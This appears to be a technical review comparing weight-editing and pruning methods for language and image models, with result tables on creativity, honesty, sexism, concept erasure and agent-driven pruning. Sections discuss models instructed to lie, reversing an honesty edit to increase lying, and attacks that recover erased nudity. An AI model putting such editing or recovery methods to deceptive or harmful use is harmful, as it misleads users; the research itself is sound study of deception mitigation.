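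The method needs very little data. When weights were chosen using one maths sample and one non-maths sample, deleting them still hurt maths the most, although it damaged other abilities more than when 500 samples of each were used. Amplifying weights chosen from a single pair of samples still raised GSM8K scores, by the same amount as with the larger sets or somewhat less.

### Divergent thinking

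Schapiro and colleagues used set difference to choose weights for amplification in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their main test was the Divergent Association Task, in which a person or model has to name ten words that are as different in meaning as possible. The score is the average distance between the first seven valid words, computed from vectors that represent word meanings. Scores from 9,297 people allow results to be expressed as human percentiles:

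| Method | Average human percentile |
|---|---|
| Weight editing | 94.1 |
| Activation steering, built from scored answers | 93.9 |
| Prompting | 87.9 |
| Activation steering, built from the editing prompts | 87.8 |

The difference of 0.2 percentile points between editing and the better version of steering means little, but the two methods needed different data. To build that steering vector, Schapiro and colleagues had to collect answers to the same word task, score them, and contrast the best quarter with the worst. The edit needed only the short creative and uncreative instructions. A steering vector built from those instructions did no better than prompting.

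The reported results use the best combination of cutoff, edit strength and prompt set for each model, so the average probably makes the edit look somewhat better than it is. The edit did make the models less repetitive. Before editing, the ten most common words made up about a quarter of each model's answers on average, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common words in models from all three families. Editing reduced the share of the ten most common words by 10.2 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for steering.

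Naming unrelated words is a narrow test of creativity, so Schapiro and colleagues also recruited 720 people to rate longer answers. The models suggested uses for everyday objects such as a brick or a fork in the Alternative Uses Test, and designed a game-show challenge in the Task Task. Each rater judged five answers from an unedited model and five from the same model after editing or steering, without knowing which were which. The edits used the settings that had worked best on the word task.

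Averaged over the six models, editing had these effects, measured as the difference in ratings divided by their spread:

| Task | Rating | Effect of editing |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | Originality | +0.36 |
| Alternative uses | Surprise | +0.43 |
| Game-show challenge | Originality | +0.40 |
| Game-show challenge | Creativity | +0.24 |

These improvements are small to moderate. On the alternative-uses task, the gain in originality was statistically significant for four models and the gain in surprise for five. Steering didn't reliably improve the ratings on either task, even though it had matched editing on the word task. The steering vector came from answers to the word task, which may be why its effect didn't carry over.

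The significance tests treat each rater as an independent sample, but for each model, task and method, the raters judged the same 20 unedited and 20 altered answers. The tests therefore give good evidence about those answers but weaker evidence about any new answers the models write.

The edits made answers more original but less useful. One edited model suggested hollowing out a book to make a giant marimba, which raters scored more than one standard deviation above their average for originality and 0.42 below it for utility. Schapiro and colleagues note that the unedited models' answers already showed this trade-off. Whether the loss of usefulness counts as damage depends on whether the user wants to brainstorm or needs a workable plan.

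Steering reduced the similarity between a model's answers more than editing did in the alternative-uses task (6.6% versus 2.4%), but less in the game-show task (3.0% versus 5.5%). Human raters evidently do not always find more varied answers more original.

The edits also reduced factual knowledge somewhat, with the 3.1-point average drop on MMLU mentioned earlier, whereas amplifying the maths weights had caused no meaningful loss. Choosing settings for their effect on the word task does not protect factual knowledge.

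### Orders to lie

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues ran the most demanding comparison, since they chose settings on validation data and set limits on side effects before testing. They tested their honesty edit on LIARS' BENCH and on AI Liar, a set of 1,012 general-knowledge questions that come with an instruction to lie. When ordered to deceive a user about whether neon is normally a gas, the unedited Llama-3.1-8B replied that neon is a liquid at room temperature. After the edit, the model confirmed that neon is a gas.

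They compared graded contrast with set difference, with steering at a single layer, and with a system prompt telling the model to be honest. These are the percentages of honest replies on four models, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Test | Unedited | Graded contrast | Set difference | Steering | Honest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | LIARS' BENCH | 31.0 | 87.7 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 66.7 |
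| Llama-3.1-8B | AI Liar | 27.7 | 90.5 | 71.9 | 88.8 | 26.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | LIARS' BENCH | 68.4 | 90.8 | 82.6 | 78.1 | 81.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | AI Liar | 47.8 | 78.5 | 64.8 | 68.5 | 50.9 |
| Falcon3-3B | LIARS' BENCH | 80.9 | 90.8 | 78.0 | 84.2 | 81.9 |
| Falcon3-3B | AI Liar | 73.3 | 79.0 | 77.8 | 72.4 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | LIARS' BENCH | 81.7 | 94.4 | 79.9 | 91.1 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | AI Liar | 66.5 | 81.7 | 66.8 | 77.5 | 60.7 |

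Graded contrast comes first in every row, but some of its leads are small. It beats the next method by 10.0 points for Phi-4-mini on AI Liar but by only 1.2 points for Falcon3-3B. Averaged over the four models, it beats steering by 6.7 points on LIARS' BENCH and 5.6 points on AI Liar.

The OLMo-2-7B row in the published table is hard to trust because the same paper's study of model size gives different figures. The table gives 72.5% on LIARS' BENCH for graded contrast and 69.1% for the honest prompt, while the study gives 60.3% and 77.5%, which puts the prompt well ahead. A wider choice of edit strengths might explain the difference for graded contrast, but not for the honest prompt.

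The table's averages do not match its rows either. The edit's five scores on LIARS' BENCH average 87.2%, but the printed average is 84.9%. The printed average fits if the fifth model is OLMo-2-1B, a smaller model covered in the appendices. The paper's headline leads of 6.2 and 4.6 points come from these averages, so the individual rows are more reliable. On OLMo-2-1B, the honest prompt scored 3.4 points higher than the edit on LIARS' BENCH, and the edit scored about the same as steering on AI Liar. Both differences were within the noise.

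The edit also benefited from a wider search for settings. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues wrote five families of target and reference prompts, some of which presented the false answer as fiction or as an honest mistake, and tried each with six edit strengths. This gave 30 options per model, compared with 15 for steering and 3 for the honest prompt. When they used the single best family for all models, the edit's average lead over the strongest alternative shrank to 1.8 points on LIARS' BENCH and −0.3 points on AI Liar, neither of which is clearly different from zero. Much of the edit's advantage therefore depends on tailoring it to each model.

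A small human study suggests a bias in the other direction. Four raters judged replies from LIARS' BENCH, and their verdicts were compared with those of GPT-5.6, which had graded the main results. GPT-5.6 rated steering 25 points more honest than the raters did, and the honest prompt 28 points more honest, mainly because it often counted hedged replies as honest. It rated the edit 4 points less honest than the raters did. The sample deliberately included many replies on which automatic graders disagreed, so these gaps are probably larger than they would be over the whole test.

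AI Liar's results rely on keyword matching, with no model as a judge. The team reports that a keyword grader favoured their edit by about 30 points until they added a model as a judge. AI Liar's scores are therefore less trustworthy than those from LIARS' BENCH.

### What the honesty edit costs

The limits on side effects covered perplexity and honesty, but not knowledge or the following of ordinary instructions. The edit did worse than its rivals on both. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measured instruction following with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with format requirements that a program can check. They also wrote 150 legitimate requests for false statements, such as a story in which a character says something untrue. The average changes over five models, with OLMo-2-1B as the fifth, were:

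| Change in percentage points | Graded contrast | Steering | Honest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | −3.4 | −1.8 | −1.3 |
| IFEval instructions followed | −6.2 | −2.0 | −0.3 |
| Legitimate requests granted | −10.9 | −6.7 | −7.9 |

Losses varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Qwen2.5-3B lost 0.7 points on MMLU, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.4. Steering lowered Llama's score by almost as much, 8.3 points, but lowered most of the other models' scores only slightly. The largest loss on IFEval was 12 points, on Phi-4-mini.

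MMLU results were worse in a second test, where the models had to generate answers to questions the unedited model could already answer. Llama's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 60.5% with the edit and to 66.4% with steering, but only to 89.9% with the honest prompt. Scores on such questions have little room to rise, so the choice of questions explains part of the drop. Still, an edit that passes a perplexity check can seriously damage a model's answers.

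When the edited models failed to grant a legitimate request, they usually corrected the false claim instead of refusing. Llama complied with 98% of role-play requests before the edit and 54% after it. This drop is not surprising, because the target prompts used to select weights for LIARS' BENCH asked for wrong answers in a fictional setting. Llama's overall loss was larger with steering (33 points) than with the edit (29 points). On Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-3B, the honest prompt caused a larger loss than either steering or the edit.

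Some of these losses seem avoidable. When the team required MMLU accuracy to stay within 5 points of the unedited model's and chose every method's settings again, graded contrast still led on average. Building the edit from 200 prompt pairs instead of 25 roughly halved Llama's loss of knowledge, but honest replies on LIARS' BENCH fell from 93.5% to 85.4%.

The edit also affects only some kinds of lying. It made no difference on the parts of LIARS' BENCH where honesty has a downside but nobody tells the model to lie.

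Reversing the edit is a poor way to make models lie, and asking the model to lie worked better. Scaling the selected weights up to four times their original size increased lying on Llama by about 12 points, but it also raised perplexity by 20% and lowered accuracy on neutral questions by 7 points.

### Where prompts and steering do better

Prompting becomes a stronger rival on some larger models. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues edited two models with 32 billion parameters, and the percentages of honest replies were:

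| Model | Test | Unedited | Graded contrast | Steering | Honest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B | LIARS' BENCH | 27.5 | 69.8 | 76.3 | 82.8 |
| OLMo-2-32B | AI Liar | 22.1 | 52.7 | 36.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | LIARS' BENCH | 21.9 | 97.4 | 81.8 | 99.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AI Liar | 21.7 | 83.0 | 58.0 | 32.9 |

On LIARS' BENCH, an honest prompt matches or beats the edit on both models and doesn't require a search for edit settings. On AI Liar, the prompt adds little, and on Llama-3.1-8B it added nothing. How well a prompt works seems to depend heavily on how the order to lie is presented. Steering also beats the edit in some cases, such as on Falcon3-10B, where it reached 96.2% on LIARS' BENCH and the edit reached 90.1%.

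The team also tried steering at several layers at once, which is a fairer comparison with an edit spread over the whole network. Averaged over five models, this steering still scored 4.2 points lower than the edit on LIARS' BENCH and 5.3 points lower on AI Liar. On Llama, it scored slightly higher than the edit on AI Liar (91.1% against 89.7%).

In a separate study, they tested whether an edit built from one kind of prompt works on others. They wrote the same facts in seven formats, which differed in where the instruction to lie appeared and what kind of answer the model had to give. One format was a conversation that already contained an answer. They built edits and single-layer steering vectors from 200 pairs of prompts in one format and tested them on all seven.

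On single-turn formats other than the one used to build the edits, the edited models gave 95.8% honest replies on average over four models, compared with 83.4% for steering and 65.3% without intervention. On Llama, steering's average success on these formats also varied more with the format that supplied the prompts, by 29.5 points compared with 2.6 for the edit.

Conversations were harder for both methods:

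| Model | Unedited | Graded contrast | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 90.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 86.5% | 82.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.0% | 66.2% | 71.9% |
| Falcon3-3B | 58.4% | 51.3% | 52.0% |

The edit made Llama and Qwen much more honest, but it made Phi and Falcon slightly less honest. Results in conversations were worse still with the settings from the main experiment. When a model had already lied and the user asked again, the edit scored an average of 14.3 points lower than the best alternative on LIARS' BENCH across five models.

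Prompting can also work better than the edit when the order to lie is in another language. With the order translated into Spanish or Chinese, the honest prompt scored about 3 points higher than the edit on Qwen2.5-3B, even though the prompt was still in English. On Phi-4-mini, the edit did better than the honest prompt and kept the model 93 to 94% honest.

A system prompt is a sensible first choice for an operator who controls it, since it takes little work and is easy to undo. The case for editing is strongest when someone else writes the prompt, because the change stays in the weights. Building the edit takes under two minutes for an 8-billion-parameter model, but the full search for settings required about 22,000 validation replies per model, twice as many as for steering.

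### Orders to be sexist

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues built their second edit, against orders to give sexist answers, from 25 questions about gender, each paired with an order to answer in a sexist way and an order to answer fairly. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters judged replies to 116 new test items. These are the percentages of sexist replies:

| Model | Unedited | Graded contrast | Set difference | Steering | Fairness prompt | Edit and prompt |
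|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5 | 32.8 | 82.8 | 75.9 | 37.9 | 5.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.5 | 3.4 | 33.6 | 14.7 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Falcon3-3B | 50.0 | 21.6 | none passed | 36.2 | 23.3 | 14.7 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 72.4 | 48.3 | 71.6 | 68.1 | 62.1 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.2 | 15.5 | 45.7 | 59.5 | 23.3 | 5.2 |
| Average | 57.9 | 24.3 | – | 50.9 | 30.2 | 11.9 |

The edit more than halves the average rate, but a one-sentence fairness prompt does nearly as well. The difference between the two is clearly larger than the noise only on OLMo-2-1B. Steering and set difference reduce the rate much less, at least within the limits on side effects.

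Combining the edit with the fairness prompt gives the best result on every model. On Llama, the edited model gave 38 sexist replies and the prompted model gave 44, but only 19 questions drew sexist replies from both. The combination gave 6. For lying, adding the honest prompt to the edit did not help on Llama, where the edit alone was already near 90%.

Human raters saw a smaller effect than the automatic judge did. They found sexist content in 53% of the unedited models' replies, 48% with the fairness prompt and 38% with the edit. On the same sample, the automatic judge's figures were 55%, 30% and 26%. The edit helped more than the prompt by both measures, but it lowered the rate by 15 points in the human ratings and 29 in the judge's. With only 40 replies in each group, the differences between groups in the human ratings are not statistically significant.

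The chosen edits raised perplexity by 4 to 14% and lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, while the fairness prompt lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Some models also became worse at following harmless style instructions, such as talking like a pirate. Llama followed 95.8% of these before the edit and 79.2% after it, and Qwen2.5-3B fell from 87.5% to 66.7%. The test had only 24 such instructions, so each one is worth about 4 points. Steering lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score just as much, while the fairness prompt lowered it only to 83.3%.

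The sexism edit also raised Llama's honest replies on LIARS' BENCH from 37.9% to 74.7%, although its prompts never mentioned lying. Like the loss of harmless styles, this suggests that the edit makes the model less likely to follow several kinds of instructions, not only sexist ones.

### Concepts in an image generator

Activation-weighted scores also work on models that produce images. *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) used them to remove styles, objects and nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model that turns random noise into an image over many small steps, guided by a text prompt.

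The model contains 16 MLPs, and Chavhan and colleagues edited only the second weight matrix in each, which plays the same role as the down matrix in a language model. To remove Van Gogh's style, for example, they used target prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and reference prompts such as "a cat". At each of the early steps, they selected a weight if it met two conditions:

- its score on the target prompts was among the top k% in its row, and
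- its score was higher on the target prompts than on the reference prompts.

They then deleted every weight that met both conditions at any of these steps. The first 10 of 50 steps were usually enough, probably because the model determines style and objects early and adds fine detail later.

A weight's size cancels when we compare its two scores, so the weight meets the second condition if its input channel is even slightly more active on the target prompts. This is the same threshold as $r = 1$ in graded contrast, which wrecked language models. It did much less damage here, perhaps because the edit was restricted to one kind of matrix. The deleted weights made up less than 3% of the matrices considered and about 0.12% of the whole model.

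Chavhan and colleagues tested their method on removing five artists' styles and compared it with four others. ESD and Concept Ablation retrain the model, Forget-Me-Not reduces the model's attention to the target prompt, and UCE changes the model's attention weights with a formula. Chavhan and colleagues used CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to measure how well images matched their prompts. For ordinary captions, they also computed FID, which measures the statistical difference between generated and real images (lower is better).

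| Method | Match to artist prompts | Match to ordinary captions | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 42.1 | 31.3 | 14.5 |
| ConceptPrune | 26.9 | 29.9 | 16.9 |
| UCE | 32.8 | 31.3 | 15.7 |
| ESD | 34.1 | 30.7 | 15.9 |
| Concept Ablation | 32.4 | 31.3 | 17.5 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 28.4 | 29.8 | 20.9 |

ConceptPrune removes the artists' styles most thoroughly. It harms ordinary images more than UCE and ESD do but less than Forget-Me-Not does, and this harm is small compared with its effect on the styles.

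The nudity test used 4,703 prompts from a collection designed to elicit inappropriate images. The unedited model produced nudity for 796 of them and the edited model for 47, a reduction of 94%. ESD reduced it by 88% and UCE by about 86%.

An attacker can still recover some of the deleted content. One attack uses access to the model's internals to make small changes to a prompt until a removed concept reappears. On models edited this way, it brought back recognisable Van Gogh images in only 2% of attempts, compared with 94% for UCE. For nudity, it succeeded in 64.8% of attempts, which was the lowest rate of any method tested but still too high to call the deletion secure.

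The team also erased ten kinds of object one at a time, including churches, parachutes and a breed of dog. An image classifier recognised the erased object in 1.8% of images on average. It recognised the remaining objects about 80% of the time, much as it did with UCE, though this ranged from about 73% to 99% depending on which object the team had erased. The comparison has no figure for the unedited model, so it is unclear how much the edits reduced recognition of the remaining objects.

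Chavhan and colleagues report that deleting the English Springer also removed a few related breeds. In another experiment, they deleted weights associated with men or with women to control the gender of people in pictures of 35 professions. This worked 87% of the time on average, but sometimes the person disappeared from the picture, especially in professions that the model associated strongly with one gender. They also warn that erasing a very large number of objects may lower the quality of all the model's images.

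## How do other ways of choosing weights compare?

Wanda's score measures how much a deletion changes the output of one layer. People who edit models usually care more about the effect on the whole model, which gradients can estimate.

### Gradient scores

Let $L$ be a loss, such as the model's error in predicting the next token of some text. Setting $W_{ij}$ to zero changes the weight by $-W_{ij}$, so if the loss responded in a straight line it would change by $-W_{ij}\,\partial L/\partial W_{ij}$. SNIP, which Lee, Ajanthan and Torr introduced in 2019 to prune networks before training, ranks weights by the size of this estimate:

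$$\text{SNIP}_{ij} = \left|W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right| .$$

To compare this with Wanda's score, let $\delta_{ti}$ be the sensitivity of the loss to output $i$ at token $t$. The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies $X_{tj}$ at every token, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \sum_t \delta_{ti}X_{tj}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products like this is never larger in size than the product of the two lists' norms. Therefore

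$$\text{SNIP}_{ij} \;\le\; |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert\,\lVert\delta_i\rVert .$$

The product of the first two factors is Wanda's score. The third factor is the same for every weight in a row, so the bound ranks weights within a row exactly as Wanda does. SNIP's ranking can differ because its score equals the bound times $|\cos\theta_{ij}|$, where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between $X_j$ and $\delta_i$. This last factor is near 1 if the channel's values rise and fall with the sensitivity, and near 0 if the two are unrelated.

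In the toy layer from earlier, suppose the sensitivities of the first output on the four tokens are 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their norm is 0.2, and the three weights in the first row get these scores:

| Weight | Wanda | Bound | SNIP | Estimated change in loss if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| −2.0 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.3 |

Wanda would delete the weight −2.0 first, and SNIP would delete 1.0 first. Both rank 0.5 as the most important weight, yet the signed estimate suggests that deleting it would lower the loss. SNIP discards the sign when it takes the absolute value.

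Wanda leaves out $\lVert\delta_i\rVert$, which matters most when comparing weights from different rows. If the loss barely depends on some output, every weight feeding that output has a low SNIP score, even if its Wanda score is high. This is a good reason to compare Wanda scores only within rows. QK-Wanda restores a similar factor for query and key weights without gradients.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MaZO*, deliberately drop the factor. They use importance scores to choose which weights to train when fine-tuning a model on several tasks at once. On a single token, the gradient for a row is the input vector multiplied by one number, so they replace the gradient with the input and compare weights only within rows. For one token, this doesn't change the order within a row. Across many tokens, the number varies and no longer factors out, so the cosine can change the order.

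In return, Wanda avoids the backward pass, which keeps activations from the forward pass in memory. For each linear layer, the backward pass also needs two matrix multiplications as large as the one in the forward pass, so computing gradients takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million gradient entries but only 4,096 activation norms. Zhang and colleagues note that even fine-tuning methods that train few parameters need several times the memory of running the model.

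Gradients have two other weaknesses. On text that the model already predicts well, the positive and negative terms in the sum over tokens can nearly cancel, so an important weight can get a low SNIP score. Wanda avoids this because it uses norms, which can't cancel. The straight-line estimate is also reliable only for small changes to a weight, while Wanda's score is exact within its layer even when the weight is deleted.

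Gradient scores have an advantage for editing because they can distinguish between weights in the same column. The ratio of Wanda scores on target and reference data is the same for every weight in a column, while the ratio of gradient scores also depends on the output.

### Weight-Adjusted Gradients

A recent score keeps the sign that SNIP discards. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, define it as

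$$\text{WAG}_{ij} = -W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} .$$

Multiplying a weight by $1+\epsilon$ changes the loss by about $-\epsilon\,\text{WAG}_{ij}$ when $\epsilon$ is small. Extended to deletion ($\epsilon=-1$), this approximation predicts that the loss will rise if the score is large and positive, and fall if it is large and negative.

Datta and colleagues tested the score on LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B after training them for coding, maths or common-sense questions. They ranked all the attention and MLP weights together and deleted up to two per million. On LLaMA3.2-3B, deleting about 1,500 weights, or 0.5 per million, brought accuracy close to zero on most of the tests. Deleting the same number of weights chosen by size or gradient alone did not reliably cause a collapse. With 8,000 weights deleted, Qwen3-4B answered a question about Greg sharing \$20 with his siblings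 by repeating "Greg". It still solved the problem when they chose the deleted weights by size or by gradient.

The models collapsed whether the team deleted the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring weights, even though the formula predicts that deleting the lowest-scoring ones will reduce the loss. So the size of the score seems to identify sensitive weights, but its sign doesn't reliably predict whether deleting them will raise or lower the loss.

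Datta and colleagues describe the collapse as a new failure mode, but super weights are an earlier example of it. The weights may differ, since most of the ones in this experiment were in the last layer, while super weights usually appear early in the model. The experiment didn't include Wanda's score or a search for super weights as a baseline, so it can't show whether activation norms would have found the same weights.

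Their closest comparison is with the score from SparseGPT, which also uses activations. They stored most of each model's weights in 4 bits and used different scores to choose the 5% or 10% of weight groups to keep in 16 bits. Average accuracy on two coding tests was:

| How they chose the groups | LLaMA3.2-3B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.22% | 52.29% |
| Magnitude | 29.67% | 52.69% |
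| SparseGPT's score | 34.76% | 52.44% |
| Weight-Adjusted Gradients | 35.21% | 53.25% |
| The last two combined | 36.13% | 53.61% |

On LLaMA3.2-3B, activations and gradients each beat magnitude by about five points, and the difference between the two is well within the noise. On Gemma3-12B, even the best score beats random choice by only 1.3 points.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the model's output instead of from a loss. It assigns a relevance to each output of a layer, then divides that relevance among the terms that make up the output. If output $i$ has the value $y_i$ and relevance $R_i$, the share passing through $W_{ij}$ is

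$$R_{ij} = \frac{W_{ij}x_j}{y_i}\,R_i .$$

In the two-input example at the start, the terms were 4 and 0.25, so the first weight would receive 94% of the relevance and the second 6%. Summing over tokens gives $W_{ij}\sum_t X_{tj}(R_{ti}/y_{ti})$. This has the same form as the gradient product, with $R_{ti}/y_{ti}$ in place of the sensitivity $\delta_{ti}$. Like a gradient score, it accounts for how much each output matters later in the model.

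Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, compared this score directly with Wanda's. They removed half the weights in each row, using sets of 128 C4 sequences for calibration, and measured perplexity on WikiText2 and average accuracy on a range of tests:

| Model | Measure | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | Relevance |
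|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | Perplexity | 7.98 | 24.42 | 11.52 | 11.85 |
| TinyLlama | Accuracy | 48.74% | 41.38% | 45.46% | 44.71% |
| Llama-2-7B | Perplexity | 5.48 | 16.13 | 6.94 | 7.14 |
| Llama-2-7B | Accuracy | 59.67% | 51.26% | 55.92% | 54.72% |
| Llama-3-8B | Perplexity | 6.13 | 206.82 | 9.86 | 9.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | Accuracy | 63.91% | 38.77% | 57.07% | 55.18% |

Wanda performs slightly better in five of the six comparisons and needs only forward passes. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues report that relevance propagation can outperform Wanda when given more calibration text.

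Relevance did better at finding the weights needed for one narrow task. In a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model has to supply "Mary". The team scored the weights of OPT-125m on such sentences, then removed the lowest-ranked MLP weights step by step to see how many they could remove before accuracy dropped. Both Wanda and relevance beat plain gradients by a wide margin, but relevance found the smallest set of weights that could still do the task.

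Each method used the comparison group that worked best for it, which was weights in the same row for Wanda and weights from all the layers together for relevance and gradients. We would expect this difference given the missing output factor. A narrow task probably needs some outputs much more than others, but ranking within rows keeps the same share of weights for each output.

The team also used the scores to remove unwanted behaviours from OPT. They scored each component by its relevance on C4 text minus its relevance on 93 prompts that had produced very toxic replies, then deleted the lowest-scoring components. Removing 100 MLP neurons, about 0.3% of the total, clearly lowered toxicity without raising perplexity. Removing about 7,000 individual weights, scored on repetitive replies instead of toxic ones, reduced repetition. Wanda and plain gradients brought only partial improvements.

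The toxicity results may overstate the effect on new prompts, because they come partly from the same 93 prompts that the team used to choose the neurons. The comparison may also understate how well Wanda can work. For individual weights, subtracting Wanda scores in this way is the same as graded contrast with $r=1$, which failed in the honesty experiments. A stricter threshold might have narrowed the gap.

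### Scores for whole neurons

A neuron, in the sense used here, is one entry of the wide vector inside an MLP. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and its column in the down matrix is $d_i$, it adds the vector $a_id_i$ to the MLP's output. Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026), in *Scalpel and Brush*, define an activation-weighted score for the neuron as

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|a_{ti}|\;\lVert d_i\rVert ,$$

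where $T$ is the number of tokens. This is the average length of the vector that the neuron adds, so it measures exactly how much removing that one neuron changes the MLP's output. It differs from Wanda's formula in averaging absolute activations instead of squaring them. If we combine the Wanda scores in the neuron's down column by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, we get $\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert d_i\rVert$, the squared-error version of the same quantity.

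A neuron with a high score makes a large contribution, but the score doesn't show the direction of that contribution. Two recent editing methods start from the direction instead.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, begin with a steering vector $v$. They have the model generate answers, sort them by whether they show some attribute, and take the difference between the average outputs of each attention or MLP block. For a component with weights $W$ and average input $\mu$, the importance score is

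$$g = \cos(v,\,W\mu).$$

A component is either one MLP neuron's down column or the output weights of one attention head, one of several units that run in parallel in an attention layer. For a neuron, $W\mu$ is its down column times its average activation. The cosine ignores length, so the activation's sign affects it, but the sizes of the activation and the weights do not. Wanda does nearly the opposite, keeping the sizes and ignoring direction.

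Components with $|g|$ below a cutoff stay unchanged. Each of the others gets a rank-one edit that adds a multiple of $v$ to its output, with larger edits for components whose $|g|$ is further above the cutoff. The edit moves the component's average output towards $v$ whether the component originally supported or opposed the attribute. Sun, Yan and colleagues report that, at matched performance on other tasks, the edits improve on the best steering method by an average of 17.2% in safety, 9.8% in truthfulness and 12.2% in shortening the model's reasoning.

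Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWEET*, keep both size and direction. Their method aims to stop reasoning models being misled by irrelevant information in a problem. They add distracting details to maths problems and find 20 that the model then gets wrong, having answered the original correctly. The difference in activations gives a direction $d$ of length 1, and the score of an MLP neuron is its average contribution along that direction:

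$$A_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t a_{ti}\,(d\cdot d_i).$$

Suppose one neuron has an activation of 2 on every token, a down column of length 3 and a cosine of 0.1 with the chosen direction. Another has an activation of 0.1, a column of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9. The three scores are:

| | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-weighted | 6 | 0.1 |
| Steer2Edit | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| SWEET | 0.6 | 0.09 |

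Steer2Edit favours the second neuron, which barely activates but is well aligned with $d$. SWEET favours the first because it contributes more along $d$ in total, even though most of its output points elsewhere. SWEET's edit removes only the part of the neuron's down column that lies along $d$, whereas deleting the neuron would remove its entire contribution.

Across five reasoning models, SWEET raised accuracy by an average of 11.8 points on problems with distractions and 2 points on the original problems. Fu and colleagues also adapted Steer2Edit to the same task. For two DeepSeek-R1 models, the average accuracies on five benchmarks were:

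| Method | Qwen-32B, with distractions | Qwen-32B, original | Llama-8B, with distractions | Llama-8B, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 66.4% | 75.4% | 46.1% | 60.0% |
| Steering | 70.5% | 75.5% | 52.7% | 63.2% |
| Steer2Edit | 71.0% | 76.9% | 56.4% | 65.4% |
| SWEET | 75.7% | 78.1% | 61.5% | 63.3% |

SWEET does best on the problems with distractions, but Steer2Edit does better on the original problems for the smaller model. These results are weak evidence about the ranking, because SWEET edits a quarter of all neurons with positive scores and every attention head with a positive score, so only the sign of the score matters for heads. The benefit may come mostly from choosing a good direction and editing only along it. Neither method's main comparisons include an activation-weighted score.

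### An LLM agent that prunes and edits

Koltcov and colleagues compare an activation-weighted score with a gradient score in a study where one language model modifies another. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could read the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, write its own analysis code and test up to 50 modified versions per run.

The pruning task was to remove as many MLP neurons as possible without lowering BLEU by more than 0.01 on any of three kinds of differential equation. BLEU measures how closely the text of an answer matches a reference answer, so the team also checked separately whether the solutions were correct. As baselines, they removed the same share of neurons from every layer, using the activation-weighted score, a gradient score or random choice. The gradient score is the neuron version of SNIP's: the average over tokens of activation times gradient, as an absolute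 value. The unpruned model solved 88% of the second-order equations, and the pruned models solved:

| Neurons removed | Activation-weighted | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58% | 82% | 48% |
| 10% | 58% | 68% | 22% |
| 20% | 44% | 48% | 0% |

The gradient score ranks first each time, but with just 50 equations, its lead is convincing only at 5%. None of the baselines met the BLEU requirement, even with 5% of neurons removed.

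The agent met it on the same equations in all three runs, with 12.5%, 15% and 22% of neurons removed. The agent also used activation-weighted scores, so the improvement came from other choices. In one test it also removed 20% from every layer, and its selection had a Jaccard overlap of 80% with the baseline's, but 70% of its solutions were correct, compared with 44% for the baseline. The agent had measured activations over the model's full answers, while the baseline used only the last 700 tokens. This difference in calibration text had a larger effect than switching from the activation-weighted score to the gradient score did at any level of pruning.

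How the agent spread deletions across layers also mattered. Activations in this model grow about tenfold with depth, so ranking all neurons together mostly removes those in early layers. At 30% deletion, this would remove 98% of the neurons in the first four layers. In two runs, the agent therefore ranked neurons within each layer and tested how many each group of layers could lose.

The 12.5% and 15% selections met the BLEU requirement on both hidden sets of equations, while the 22% selection narrowly missed it on one. The two successful selections shared only 86 neurons, whereas two random selections of those sizes would share about 4,700. One run had cut mainly early layers and the other mainly late ones. A low score may therefore identify neurons that can be removed, but there can be quite different sets of removable neurons.

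The agent had no clear advantage when the team also ran a proper search with the standard method. On a second task, classifying emotions in short comments, an automatic search using the activation-weighted score removed 15.9% of neurons and passed both hidden tests. The agent's runs removed 14%, 21% and 55%, but the 55% selection failed one of the tests.

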